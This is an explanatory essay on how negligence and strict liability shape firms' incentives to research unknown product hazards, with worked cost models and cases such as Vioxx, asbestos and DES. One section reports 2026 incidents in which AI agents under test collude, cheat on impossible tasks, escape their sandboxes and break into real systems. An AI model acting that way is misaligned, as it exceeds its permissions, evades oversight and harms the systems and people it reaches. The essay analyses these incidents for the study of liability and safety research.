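# Incentives to research unknown risks under negligence and strict liability

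## How negligence and strict liability treat hazards nobody has found

Tort law decides when the victim of an accident can recover losses from whoever caused it. Most discussion of its effect on safety is about care, such as whether a firm fits a guard to a machine or prints a warning on a label. The prospect of paying damages can also affect an earlier decision, whether the firm looks for dangers that nobody has yet established. The two main liability rules, negligence and strict liability, can lead to quite different outcomes for a firm that never looked, so the choice between them may change how much safety research firms do.

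The drug company Merck faced such a decision over its painkiller Vioxx. In testimony to the US Senate, Psaty (2004) dated the first suspicion to November 1996, when Merck scientists hypothesised that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like treatment. In March 2000 a Merck-funded trial showed a fivefold increase in heart attacks, according to California Healthline's *Merck Sales Associates Downplayed Safety Risks of Vioxx, House Committee Finds*. The trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, so the result could mean that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. A dedicated study could have helped to show which was true. In April the Merck scientist Edward Scolnick recommended one, with 10,000 patients on Vioxx and 10,000 on another drug, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety,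 Pressure from FDA* (2005). Merck executives turned down a study of this kind in May, according to *Recall Timeline* by Saunders Lawyers, which as a law firm is not a neutral source. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

A study like Scolnick's costs money, and its result is uncertain. A favorable result lets the company keep selling the product with better evidence behind it, while an unfavorable one means strengthening the warning, changing the product or withdrawing it, and gives future plaintiffs a document they can use. Whether the study is worth its cost to the company depends heavily on what the company would owe if it never ran the study and people were hurt anyway, which in turn depends on the liability rule.

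### The two rules when everyone knows the risk

Under **strict liability**, a firm pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Under **negligence**, it pays only if it took less than **due care**, the level of care the law requires. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident liability. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

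Shavell's survey also sets out the standard model of how the rules affect care. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm that an accident does. More care makes an accident less likely, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best level of care, x\*, is the one that minimises

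x + p(x)h.

Suppose an accident would cause $10 million in harm and the firm can choose among four levels of care. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm (the firm's expected cost under strict liability) | The firm's expected cost under negligence, with due care at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
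| $100,000 | 5% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $300,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| $500,000 | 1% | $600,000 | $500,000 |

Under strict liability the firm pays for its care and for every accident, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, and it spends $300,000 on care. Suppose that under negligence the court also sets due care at $300,000. The firm will not spend more, because it already escapes liability at that level. It will not spend less, because below x\* it must pay for accidents, and its expected cost is then at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than the x\* it would pay by complying. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, a result that the economist John Prather Brown first proved in 1973.

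What differs is who bears the harm that remains. In the example, accidents still cost $200,000 in expectation after due care, and under negligence the victims carry that loss. (Since the firm does not, it may also do too much of a risky activity, a separate difference between the rules that economists discuss as the "activity level".)

The result also requires the court to know much more under negligence than under strict liability, where it needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, the court must work out x\*, which requires knowing how care changes the risk, and then observe what the firm did.

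### When nobody knows the risk

Both calculations took p(x) as given. Now suppose that the product in the table is just as dangerous, but nobody has linked it to any injury, and the firm spends nothing on prevention.

Under strict liability, the firm's expected liability is still $1 million, even if it doesn't know about the hazard. It can reduce that amount only by discovering the hazard. This motivates a firm to investigate only if it suspects that there may be something to find, as Merck's scientists did.

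Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care the law required of a firm that did not know about a hazard. The modern American formulation, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as factors. If the injury was unforeseeable, the firm was not required to take any precaution against it, so it meets the standard by spending nothing and pays no damages. If a study revealed the hazard, the required spending would rise to $300,000, and the firm could owe damages if it spent less. On these assumptions, the firm is better off not knowing about the hazard, although society would gain from the knowledge.

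A firm's own research helps set the standard by which a court later judges it. Courts admit a firm's internal safety reports and risk analyses to show what it knew or could foresee. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing fault in AI systems, calls this principle well established in product liability law. If a firm tests and files the results away, plaintiffs can use them as evidence against it, but a firm that never tested has no such results for them to use.

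This objection to negligence is not decisive, because "foreseeable" does not mean only "foreseen by the defendant". Courts have held firms to knowledge that they failed to acquire. In 1973, a federal appeals court ruled against makers of asbestos insulation, stressing that they had neither tested their products for harmful effects nor used scientific knowledge that had been public for over 30 years, according to ELR's summary, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973). Negligence can therefore include a duty to investigate, and if courts enforced it perfectly, a firm would gain nothing by failing to investigate.

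It is hard to decide how much investigation is enough. In *Chapman Chemical Co. v. Taylor*, a case about a weedkiller dust that harms broad-leaved plants, the majority held the manufacturer responsible for the consequences however unforeseeable they were. A judge writing separately wanted a narrower duty to make such tests as were reasonably necessary, with more required for more dangerous goods. The judge argued that if one narrow-leaved plant somewhere in the world were vulnerable to the dust, the majority's reasoning would make the company liable for not having tested that plant. This objection is fair as a matter of blame, but the judge's standard requires a court to decide, after the harm has shown which test mattered, how many tests a sensible company would have run before anyone knew of the hazard.

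Economists doubt that courts can judge well whether a firm has done enough research. Courts leave out of the due care standard any part of a firm's behaviour that they cannot observe, or whose proper level they cannot calculate, so under negligence the firm has too little reason to attend to it. Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents*, gives research and development as an example. Under strict liability the firm pays for the harm either way, so it weighs these hidden precautions for itself. Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text, who under negligence may gamble that nobody will prove it. A court will often find it even harder to establish which study a company should have commissioned ten years earlier. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) compares the rules formally and finds that strict liability gives the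 right incentive to learn about a risk, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule.

If a firm cannot predict whether a court will say it should have tested for a hazard, it cannot count on ignorance to protect it from liability. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) points to earlier work showing that a negligence rule with an uncertain due care standard comes to resemble strict liability, since even a careful firm faces some chance of paying damages. A vague standard that might require research may thus prompt more of it than a precise standard that does not, though some precaution would be wasted.

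*Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) argues that negligence handles new hazards better. It models people who cannot conceive of some danger until an accident reveals it. Under either rule, everyone learns from the first lawsuit that the harm is possible. Under negligence, the court also announces a new standard of due care, from which other firms can infer how likely the harm is. Under strict liability, each firm would have to spend its own money to find that out. Negligence therefore has an advantage where many firms run the same risk and courts estimate it well. But this advantage comes only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and it gives no firm a reason to find the danger sooner. The spending that the paper counts as a cost of strict liability is itself research into risk. Some of it is needless duplication, but some may be better than what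 a court would produce.

The market may not supply the missing incentive either. Customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which can reward safety even without liability. But they cannot adjust what they pay for a hazard that neither they nor the seller has discovered.

### Why the label "strict product liability" settles little

The American legal term "strict product liability" is misleading because it suggests that manufacturers are already subject to the rule that favours research. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, points out that this liability applies only if the product has a defect, so how strict it is depends on how "defect" is defined.

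The definition that now organises American law comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential statement of legal principles that courts may adopt. It divides defects into three kinds, whose text appears in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, and the seller is liable even if it took all possible care. Daughety and Reinganum's example is a mouse in a soft-drink bottle.
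- A **design defect** exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the *foreseeable* risks of harm and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The example here is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a moderate rear-end collision.
- A **warning defect** exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the *foreseeable* risks and their omission had the same result, as with an inadequate label on a hazardous product.

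The definitions of design and warning defects include foreseeability, but the definition of a manufacturing defect does not. Geistfeld concludes that courts in effect apply negligence to design and warnings, because a seller whose design or warning passes a cost-benefit test is not liable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that courts adopted strict liability so that injured people would not have to prove negligence, and that the doctrine then drifted back towards negligence.

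If a drug has an undiscovered side effect, or an insulating fibre is toxic in a way nobody has found, the danger is present in every unit sold, even though each is made exactly as designed. Claims about such dangers are therefore mostly about design and warnings, for which liability is largely no longer strict.

Under the older consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary consumers expect. On one reading, the seller is then liable even for a risk that science could not have revealed when the product was sold. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, finds that about half of US states have abandoned or restricted the test for design defects. Some strict liability systems also have a development-risk defence, which frees producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

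In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a suit by a former shipyard worker with asbestosis, the California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers. It held that even "strict" liability for failure to warn covers only dangers that were known or knowable through the science of the time. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported two predictions about incentives, which could both be true. Business groups had warned that a ruling for the worker would discourage new products, and the trial lawyers' association had replied that it would encourage manufacturers to do more safety research.

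### Finding a danger and reducing it

"Safety research" covers two activities that liability may affect differently. **Hazard research**, such as Scolnick's proposed trial, is testing or study to find out whether a product or activity is dangerous, and how dangerous. **Safety innovation** produces a new or cheaper way to reduce a risk, such as a cheaper way to shield a car's fuel tank. In the model, a firm learns which p(x) it faces through hazard research, while safety innovation changes p(x) so that the same spending results in fewer accidents.

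A liability rule can encourage research into better precautions without encouraging research into unknown hazards. Geistfeld reports an argument by the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner that strict liability for manufacturing defects pushes sellers to improve quality-control technology. With bottles, for example, the seller already knows that some will be faulty, so it has little to discover about the hazard but would benefit greatly from a better way to catch the faulty ones.

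The distinction also applies to artificial intelligence research. A **frontier developer** is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An **evaluation** tests what such a model can do or tends to do, before or after release, and is usually hazard research. **Alignment research** is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not, so it includes both kinds of research.

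Whether AI harms are foreseeable is already disputed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a developer's negligence may be hard to prove because AI agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) proposes a mechanism for one familiar failure, the invention of false legal citations, and argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk once it can be calculated from a model's architecture and input. It predicts that lawyers who file the false citations will face the immediate consequences, and that claims against the vendors may follow.

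## Sorting hazards by whether research could find them

Disputes about whether a harm was foreseeable often run together dangers that a firm could have looked up, dangers that it could have found by research and dangers that nobody could have found. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, separate dangers that science has not recognised from those that science has recognised but the particular firm has not. Dividing the unrecognised dangers by whether research would reveal them gives three classes:

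- An **overlooked hazard** is one that scientists have established but the firm has not learned of.
- A **discoverable hazard** is unknown to everyone, but research at a reasonable price would reveal it.
- An **undiscoverable hazard** is one that no available method would reveal. In product liability law, such a defect is a **development risk**.

The price of research is reasonable if the expected benefit to the firm and its potential victims combined exceeds the cost. Some hazards could be found by a known method, but not at a reasonable price. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars on the road would take billions of miles, and perhaps hundreds of years. A hazard that only such a study would reveal is in practice undiscoverable.

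### What liability can do in each class

Liability for overlooked hazards can spread knowledge that already exists. The asbestos makers in *Borel* faced this kind of claim, since the science had been public for decades. Looking things up still costs money, and Faure and colleagues argue that the law should expect more of firms that can acquire information easily. A chemical manufacturer should know the literature on its own solvent, while a small workshop that uses the solvent may reasonably not know it.

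When research could reveal a hazard, liability can lead to knowledge that no one yet has. Firms are often well placed to do this research. The economists Finsinger and Simon, whom Faure and colleagues quote, observe that producers have historically been the first to collect hints, and then evidence, of such dangers.

Research cannot help with an undiscoverable hazard. Damages shift the loss from victims to the firm, and the prospect of paying them may lead the firm to sell less or leave the market. Whether that is a gain or a loss depends on how dangerous the product turns out to be, which nobody knows when the firm decides. Faure and colleagues give the example of a swine flu vaccine whose makers would sell it only after the US government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuits. They also report Peter Huber's argument that a firm may keep selling an old product with familiar risks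 because it fears the unknown risks of a safer replacement.

Shifting the loss can still be worthwhile as insurance, depending on who can bear the uncertainty better. Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, finds that strict liability spreads uncertainty better when harms are uncorrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the firm does, while negligence spreads it better when harms are correlated and victims are numerous. A toxic effect present in every unit of a popular product is closer to the second case, because one discovery can bring thousands of claims against the same firm.

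### The dispute over care

Scholars disagree about whether liability for an undiscoverable hazard also changes how carefully firms behave. According to Faure and colleagues, Schäfer and Ott argue that it cannot. A firm decides how much to spend on care by estimating how much each precaution lowers the probability of an accident, and it cannot estimate this for an accident whose cause nobody suspects. Schäfer and Ott therefore oppose liability for development risks. But they grant that liability can reward research into whether a seemingly harmless activity is dangerous.

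Calabresi and Klevorick take the other side in *Four Tests for Liability in Torts* (1985). According to Faure and colleagues, the paper compares judging negligence by what people knew when the firm acted with judging it by what people know at trial. Under the second test, a firm cannot tell what standard it will have to meet and may take too much care or too little.

These invented figures show how a firm can take too much care. A firm expects its product to cause $1 million in harm and sees a 30% chance that a court will find it negligent, so it expects to pay $300,000 in damages. An extra precaution costs $100,000, lowers the expected harm to $940,000 and cuts the chance of a negligence finding to 10%. The firm buys the precaution because its expected damages fall by $206,000 to $94,000, but the $100,000 spent prevents only $60,000 of expected harm to society.

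The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schäfer and Ott ask whether a firm can aim a precaution at a danger it cannot identify, while Calabresi and Klevorick ask whether the threat of liability changes what the firm does. That threat can lead a firm to take general precautions, such as selling to a few customers first or keeping records that would allow a quick recall. How much these achieve depends on the product. Page (1983), in *Generic Product Risks*, notes that only withdrawal can eliminate the danger of a toxic product, and that warnings work only for hazards people know about. For a drug with an unsuspected side effect, Schäfer and Ott are therefore nearly right that the firm cannot take precautions against it, and liability works mainly by changing how much of the drug the firm sells.

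Their concession about research matters because a firm deciding whether to pay for a study does not know whether it faces a discoverable hazard, an undiscoverable one or none. If courts could always tell the two kinds of hazard apart, they could excuse firms for undiscoverable hazards without weakening the incentive to look for the others. But if courts sometimes excuse a firm for a hazard it could have found, the firm gains less from research. If they sometimes hold a firm liable for a hazard it could not have found, firms may do too much research or abandon useful products.

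Faure and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer. Firms may do too little research if they are judged by what was known at the time, and too much if they are judged by what was learned later. The researchers advise caution in imposing liability for unknown dangers when the product serves an important social goal, as a new cancer drug does.

### Unknown odds and unimagined harms

The economist Frank Knight distinguished **risk**, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, from **uncertainty**, where they do not. A car insurer faces something close to risk because it has records of millions of accidents, while the maker of a new kind of product usually faces uncertainty.

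Uncertainty affects the choice of liability rule because it lets reasonable people disagree about the danger. In Franzoni's model of such disagreement, a firm under strict liability chooses precautions based on its own beliefs, while under negligence the court should set due care based on the victim's beliefs. By the same reasoning, a firm that believes its product is safe has little reason to research the risks even under strict liability, because it expects little liability. When the victim is more pessimistic than the firm, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages above the actual harm.

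Some hazards are ones that nobody has thought of, so people cannot even be uncertain about them. Chakravarty and colleagues model hazards of this kind. Nobody can commission a study of such a hazard, although a broad study may find it by chance.

In a common middle case, the firm can foresee a type of harm but not the mechanism that would produce it. Merck's scientists could suspect that Vioxx might cause heart disease without knowing how. The large trial that Scolnick recommended would have counted heart attacks in both groups, which requires no theory of their cause. Foreseeing the type of harm is therefore often enough to make a hazard discoverable, unless the harm is too rare or too slow to show up in the study, or appears only in conditions that the testers did not think to create.

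### Classifying a case

To place a particular hazard, an assessor can ask four questions about the time at which the firm acted:

1. **Who had early signs?** Published findings point to an overlooked hazard. Signs inside the firm suggest that it knew where to look.
2. **Which test existed?** The test must have been available then, and it must have been capable of showing this harm.
3. **What did the test cost?** The relevant figure includes the delay to the product and the cost of the other tests that looked equally promising.
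4. **How long did the harm take to appear?** If the answer is decades, no study of users could have finished before the sale.

DES, a synthetic estrogen that doctors routinely prescribed to prevent miscarriage, is a difficult example. According to Page, US regulators approved it in 1947, and in 1971 researchers linked it to a vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Estimates of how many women were exposed range from three to four million.

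Because of the 24-year delay, a human trial could not have found the danger before the sale. Even a careful trial would probably have followed the mothers, while the cancer developed in their daughters. Researchers would have had to follow the daughters until the age at which it appears. Tracking them from the start might have revealed the danger sooner and spared later patients, but it could not have protected the first ones.

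Animals mature much faster than people, so the classification depends on whether a laboratory could have dosed pregnant animals, raised their offspring and seen the cancer. If it could have, the hazard was discoverable, and the study would probably have cost little compared with the sales at stake. If the offspring would have stayed healthy, the hazard was undiscoverable until the daughters grew up. Page classes the danger as unknown when the women took the drug, which leaves open whether research could have found it. For generic risks unknown at the time of sale, Page favours strict liability whether or not they were discoverable, but expects it to provide only a "modest incentive" to improve safety.

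### AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was accidentally impossible.

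In September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during similar tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The hazards in these incidents do not all belong in the same class. The general tendency to cheat was already known. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that it has studied for a decade, and The Decoder notes that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier reports on its models.

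Anthropic could easily have discovered the open connection in its tests by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet. The company's records also contained evidence of it. According to McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Anthropic searched its old runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents among roughly 141,000 runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Checking for internet access would not have prevented every incident, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave internet access to the model, which then took unauthorised actions.

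OpenAI's case falls in the middle category. Its agents escaped through software flaws that nobody had reported, so the exact route was very hard to predict. But the test measured whether models could find and exploit unknown flaws, so a developer running it could foresee that the models might find one in their own enclosure.

OpenAI also had signs of the specific behaviour. By its own account, an agent tried to break through the enclosure on May 8, and agents were leaving notes for one another by May 13. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the test, but advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI found and repaired a serious compromise on July 5 and 6, then resumed testing on July 7, the day before the activity that led to the Hugging Face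 attack began. By then the hazard had been found but overlooked, because people inside the company had seen the message board but word of its significance had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response.

It was harder to know how far a particular model would go. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It later built a simulated version and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while seven other models ranged from 12% to 39%. These rates may be too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model also believed, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Still, the gap is wide enough that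 running the test before release would have shown Mythos 5 to be unusual.

### The error of judging discoverability in hindsight

This does not mean Anthropic should have run that test, because the company designed it after learning which conditions mattered. Suppose a developer can think of 200 equally plausible scenarios and testing each costs $20,000. After an accident, the hazard seems to have been discoverable for $20,000, but the cost of discovery is that of the whole search, up to $4 million, because the developer could not have known beforehand which scenario to test.

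Courts can make the same error. Ben-Shahar (1997) notes in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* that they often judge a design using information that emerged only after people had used the product. Asbestos is a prominent example.

Weak signals also look stronger once people know the outcome. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers that choice a mistake, but no one could have inferred from a drop of that size that the model would attack real systems.

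A firm has a weaker claim that a hazard was obvious only in hindsight if it had already narrowed down where to look. Anthropic had built training exercises around impossible tasks before the incidents, so it had more reason to test an impossible hacking task than if that had been one of 200 equally likely ideas. OpenAI's June alert was also more specific than a small change in a test score. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings, while OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". To decide between these accounts, an assessor would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had received and how many of those were false alarms.

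## Calculating what research is worth to the firm under each rule

Finding a discoverable hazard is worth more to the firm and its potential victims combined than the research costs, but the firm counts only its own share of that benefit, and the size of that share depends on the liability rule. Shavell's 1992 article on the incentive to learn about risk is the standard source for this calculation.

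Shavell's article relaxes an assumption behind the earlier finding that strict liability and negligence lead to the same care. Polinsky (1987), in *Optimal Liability When the Injurer's Information About the Victim's Loss is Imperfect*, notes that either rule can produce the right behaviour only if the injurer knows the victim's loss before deciding whether to act. In Shavell's model, the firm does not know the risk at first and chooses whether to pay to learn more.

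### The model

A firm sells a product whose hazard is either mild or severe. It doesn't know which, but it knows the probability q that the hazard is severe. For Merck in 2000, the mild case was that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and the severe case was that Vioxx had damaged them. The firm can pay c for research that reveals the hazard before it chooses its level of care, or it can choose without knowing.

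The firm has to do the research before it chooses its level of care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) stress in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that what a firm learns after acting cannot change the precautions it took.

To simplify the first calculation, we assume that the firm cares only about its expected costs and can pay any damages, that the research always gives the right answer, and that every victim sues and proves the cause.

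Let M(x) be the cost of care plus expected harm when the firm spends x on care and the hazard is mild, and let S(x) be the same total when the hazard is severe. Call the best level of care m for a mild hazard, s for a severe one, and u when nobody knows which it is. Without research the expected total is (1 − q)M(u) + qS(u). With research it is (1 − q)M(m) + qS(s). The **value of information**, V, is the difference between them:

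V = (1 − q)[M(u) − M(m)] + q[S(u) − S(s)]

The first term is the saving from dropping needless precautions when the hazard turns out to be mild. The second is the saving from adding precautions when it turns out to be severe. Neither term can be negative, because m and s are by definition the best choices for their hazards. If the firm should take the same care whatever the research finds, V is zero. Society gains from the research when V exceeds c.

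### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. An accident costs 1,000. The hazard is mild with probability 0.8 and severe with probability 0.2. The firm can choose among three levels of care:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident if mild | Chance of an accident if severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Medium | 10 | 0.2% | 12% |
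| High | 40 | 0.1% | 2% |

Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives the total cost to society:

| Care | Total if mild | Total if severe | Expected total if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 200 | 44 |
| Medium | 12 | 130 | 35.6 |
| High | 41 | 60 | 44.8 |

The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by their probabilities. For medium care, it is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 130 = 35.6. This is the lowest figure in the column, so medium care is best if the firm does no research.

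With research, the firm can take low care against a mild hazard, for a total of 5, and high care against a severe one, for a total of 60. The expected total is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16. The research is therefore worth 35.6 − 16 = 19.6 to society, before subtracting its cost. Finding a mild hazard contributes 0.8 × (12 − 5) = 5.6 of this, and finding a severe one contributes most of the value, 0.2 × (130 − 60) = 14, even though it is less likely.

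### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost equals the total cost to society, so research lowers it from 35.6 to 16, a gain of 19.6. As Faure and colleagues explain, the firm bears all the costs and receives all the benefits of the research, so it does the research exactly when it is socially worthwhile.

Strict liability does not produce as much research as possible. If the study cost 22, the firm would rightly decline to run it, because the study would cost 2.4 more than it saved.

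### Negligence judged by what the firm knew

Under negligence, what research is worth to the firm depends on how the court sets due care for a firm that did none. Under one approach, the **actual-knowledge rule**, the court requires the care that was best given what the firm actually knew.

A firm that did no research must then take medium care, which costs 10, and it owes nothing whether the hazard is mild or severe. A firm that did the research must take low care if the hazard is mild and high care if it is severe, so it expects to spend 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8. Research is therefore worth only 10 − 8 = 2 to the firm. If the firm learns that the hazard is mild, it saves 10, an expected saving of 8, but if it learns that the hazard is severe, it must spend another 30, an expected cost of 6.

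If the research costs 5, society would gain 14.6 from it, but the firm would lose 3 and so does not do it.

The rest of the benefit from research goes to the victims. Without research, they bear expected harm of 25.6 and receive no compensation, because the firm took due care. With research, they bear 8. Their gain of 17.6 and the firm's gain of 2 add up to the 19.6 that the research is worth to society, but the firm has no reason to count the victims' gain.

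Under this rule a firm can even be worse off for knowing. The next table changes only the probability that the hazard is severe:

| Chance that the hazard is severe | Value of research to society | Value of research to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 | 6 |
| 20% | 19.6 | 2 |
| 28% | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| 30% | 25.2 | 28 |

As the chance of a severe hazard rises from 10% to 28%, the research becomes more valuable to society and less valuable to the firm. At 28% the firm would refuse the research even if it were free, because it would expect to spend 11.2 on care with the research and only 10 without it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show more generally that, for a firm that cares only about expected costs, information has negative value whenever it would raise average spending on care.

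The incentive reverses at about 29%. Above that point, high care is best even when nobody knows which hazard is real, so a firm that does no research must spend 40. It can then use research to show that spending less is safe. The change would be less abrupt if there were more than three levels of care. A court can therefore encourage research without ruling on it, by demanding strong precautions from firms that leave serious suspicions unresolved. But it would have to demand these precautions only where the suspicion justified them, or firms would waste money on them.

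In this example, information is worth 2 to the firm and 19.6 to society, which contradicts Bajtelsmit and Thistle's conclusion that it is worth more to the firm than to society under negligence, including this form of it. They count the harm that victims bear after the research as a new loss, as if victims would otherwise have been compensated. But under this rule, a firm that takes medium care without knowing the risk pays victims nothing.

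Faure and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the information is worth less to the firm than to society. That is usually the case that matters, but in the last row of the table the research is worth 28 to the firm and only 25.2 to society. Whether the firm's incentive is too weak or too strong depends on whether research would make victims safer on average. If it would, the incentive is too weak by the amount of the victims' gain. In the last row, research mostly relieves the firm of precautions that were protecting people, so the incentive is too strong.

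### Negligence judged by the true hazard

A court could instead require the care that was best for the hazard as it really was, whether or not the firm knew about it. Under this **true-hazard rule**, due care is low for a mild hazard and high for a severe one. A firm that has done no research has three options:

- **Low care** is enough if the hazard is mild. If it is severe, the firm expects to pay damages of 200, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 200 = 40.
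- **Medium care** costs 10. It is more than enough for a mild hazard but too little for a severe one, so the firm also expects to pay 0.2 × 120 = 24 in damages, for a total of 34.
- **High care** costs 40 and always avoids liability.

Without research, the firm would choose medium care and expect to pay 34. With research, it would take exactly the care required and expect to pay 8. The research is therefore worth 26 to the firm, 6.4 more than it is worth to society.

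The firm's incentive is too strong because research lets it escape liability entirely, while society gains only from fewer or less harmful accidents. Without the research, the firm pays for every accident from a severe hazard, and victims bear an expected 1.6 of uncompensated harm from mild ones. With the research, the firm always meets the standard, so victims bear all the remaining harm, which is 8. The firm ignores this increase of 6.4 when it decides whether to do the research. If the research costs 22, for example, the firm does it and gains 4, while society loses 2.4.

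Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, reach this conclusion for firms that buy legal advice before acting. When the advice is about what a correctly decided case would cost them, firms buy the right amount under strict liability and too much under negligence. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, that article's negligence rule is the true-hazard rule. The literature can seem to disagree about whether negligence encourages too little research or too much because the answer depends on what knowledge the court uses to judge the firm.

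Kaplow and Shavell also find that, under both rules, firms buy too much advice about mistakes the legal system will make. A company that learns courts consistently undervalue a certain kind of injury can save money by cutting its precautions against that injury, which leaves victims worse off. Some of what companies spend on studying their legal risk therefore does nothing for safety, even under strict liability.

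In this example, the true-hazard rule distorts research decisions less than the actual-knowledge rule. It leads to wasteful research only when the research costs between 19.6 and 26, wasting at most 6.4. The actual-knowledge rule deters useful research that costs between 2 and 19.6, and the loss can reach 17.6. Other figures could reverse this ranking. The true-hazard rule also penalises firms for hazards they could not have discovered.

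### Negligence judged by the decision to research

Under the remaining rule, the **research-duty rule**, the court asks whether the research was worth its cost, given what people could have known when the firm decided. If it was, the court requires the care that the findings would have called for. If it was not, the court accepts medium care. The firm then does the research exactly when c is at most 19.6.

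To see why, suppose first that the research cost, c, is 19.6 or less, so the court expects the firm to do the research. A firm that skips it has the same options as under the true-hazard rule and expects to pay at least 34. A firm that does it expects to pay c plus 8 for care, or at most 27.6, so doing the research is cheaper.

A firm can avoid both research and liability by always taking high care. According to Faure and colleagues, Shavell proves that this is never cheaper for the firm than doing research when research is worth its cost. Always taking high care protects victims at least as well as adjusting care to the findings, so if society still does better with research, the whole advantage must come from lower spending by the firm. In the example, always taking high care would cost 40.

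If the research costs more than 19.6, medium care is enough to avoid liability, and the firm pays 10. Research would still let the firm take low care if the hazard turned out to be mild, accepting expected damages of 5 instead of spending 10. This is worth only 0.8 × 5 = 4, far less than the research costs, so the firm doesn't do the research.

A court could also impose a harsher penalty by making the firm pay for all the harm if it skipped a study worth doing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, following Shavell, call this kind of rule "complete" negligence. If the firm skipped the research, it would then expect to pay 35.6 instead of 34, which would not change its decision.

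The results for all four rules are as follows:

| Rule | Firm's expected cost without research | Firm's expected cost with research, before paying for it | Firm does the research if c is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 35.6 | 16 | 19.6 |
| Negligence, actual knowledge | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Negligence, true hazard | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| Negligence, research duty (research worth its cost) | 34 | 8 | 19.6 |

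Negligence can encourage research when courts judge the firm's decision whether to do research, but not when they judge only what the firm knew. Faure and colleagues conclude that courts should accept a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge only if further research by the firm would have cost more than it was worth. A manufacturer with unusual access to data about its own product may fail this test even when the hazard was new to science.

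### What a court must know to judge research that nobody did

The research-duty rule matches strict liability only if the court can work out V and c for a study that was never done. According to Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the court must decide whether the probability and value of success, as they stood when the firm could have investigated, justified the cost. In the example, it would have to reconstruct the 20% chance of a severe hazard and the accident rates for precautions that the firm may never have considered.

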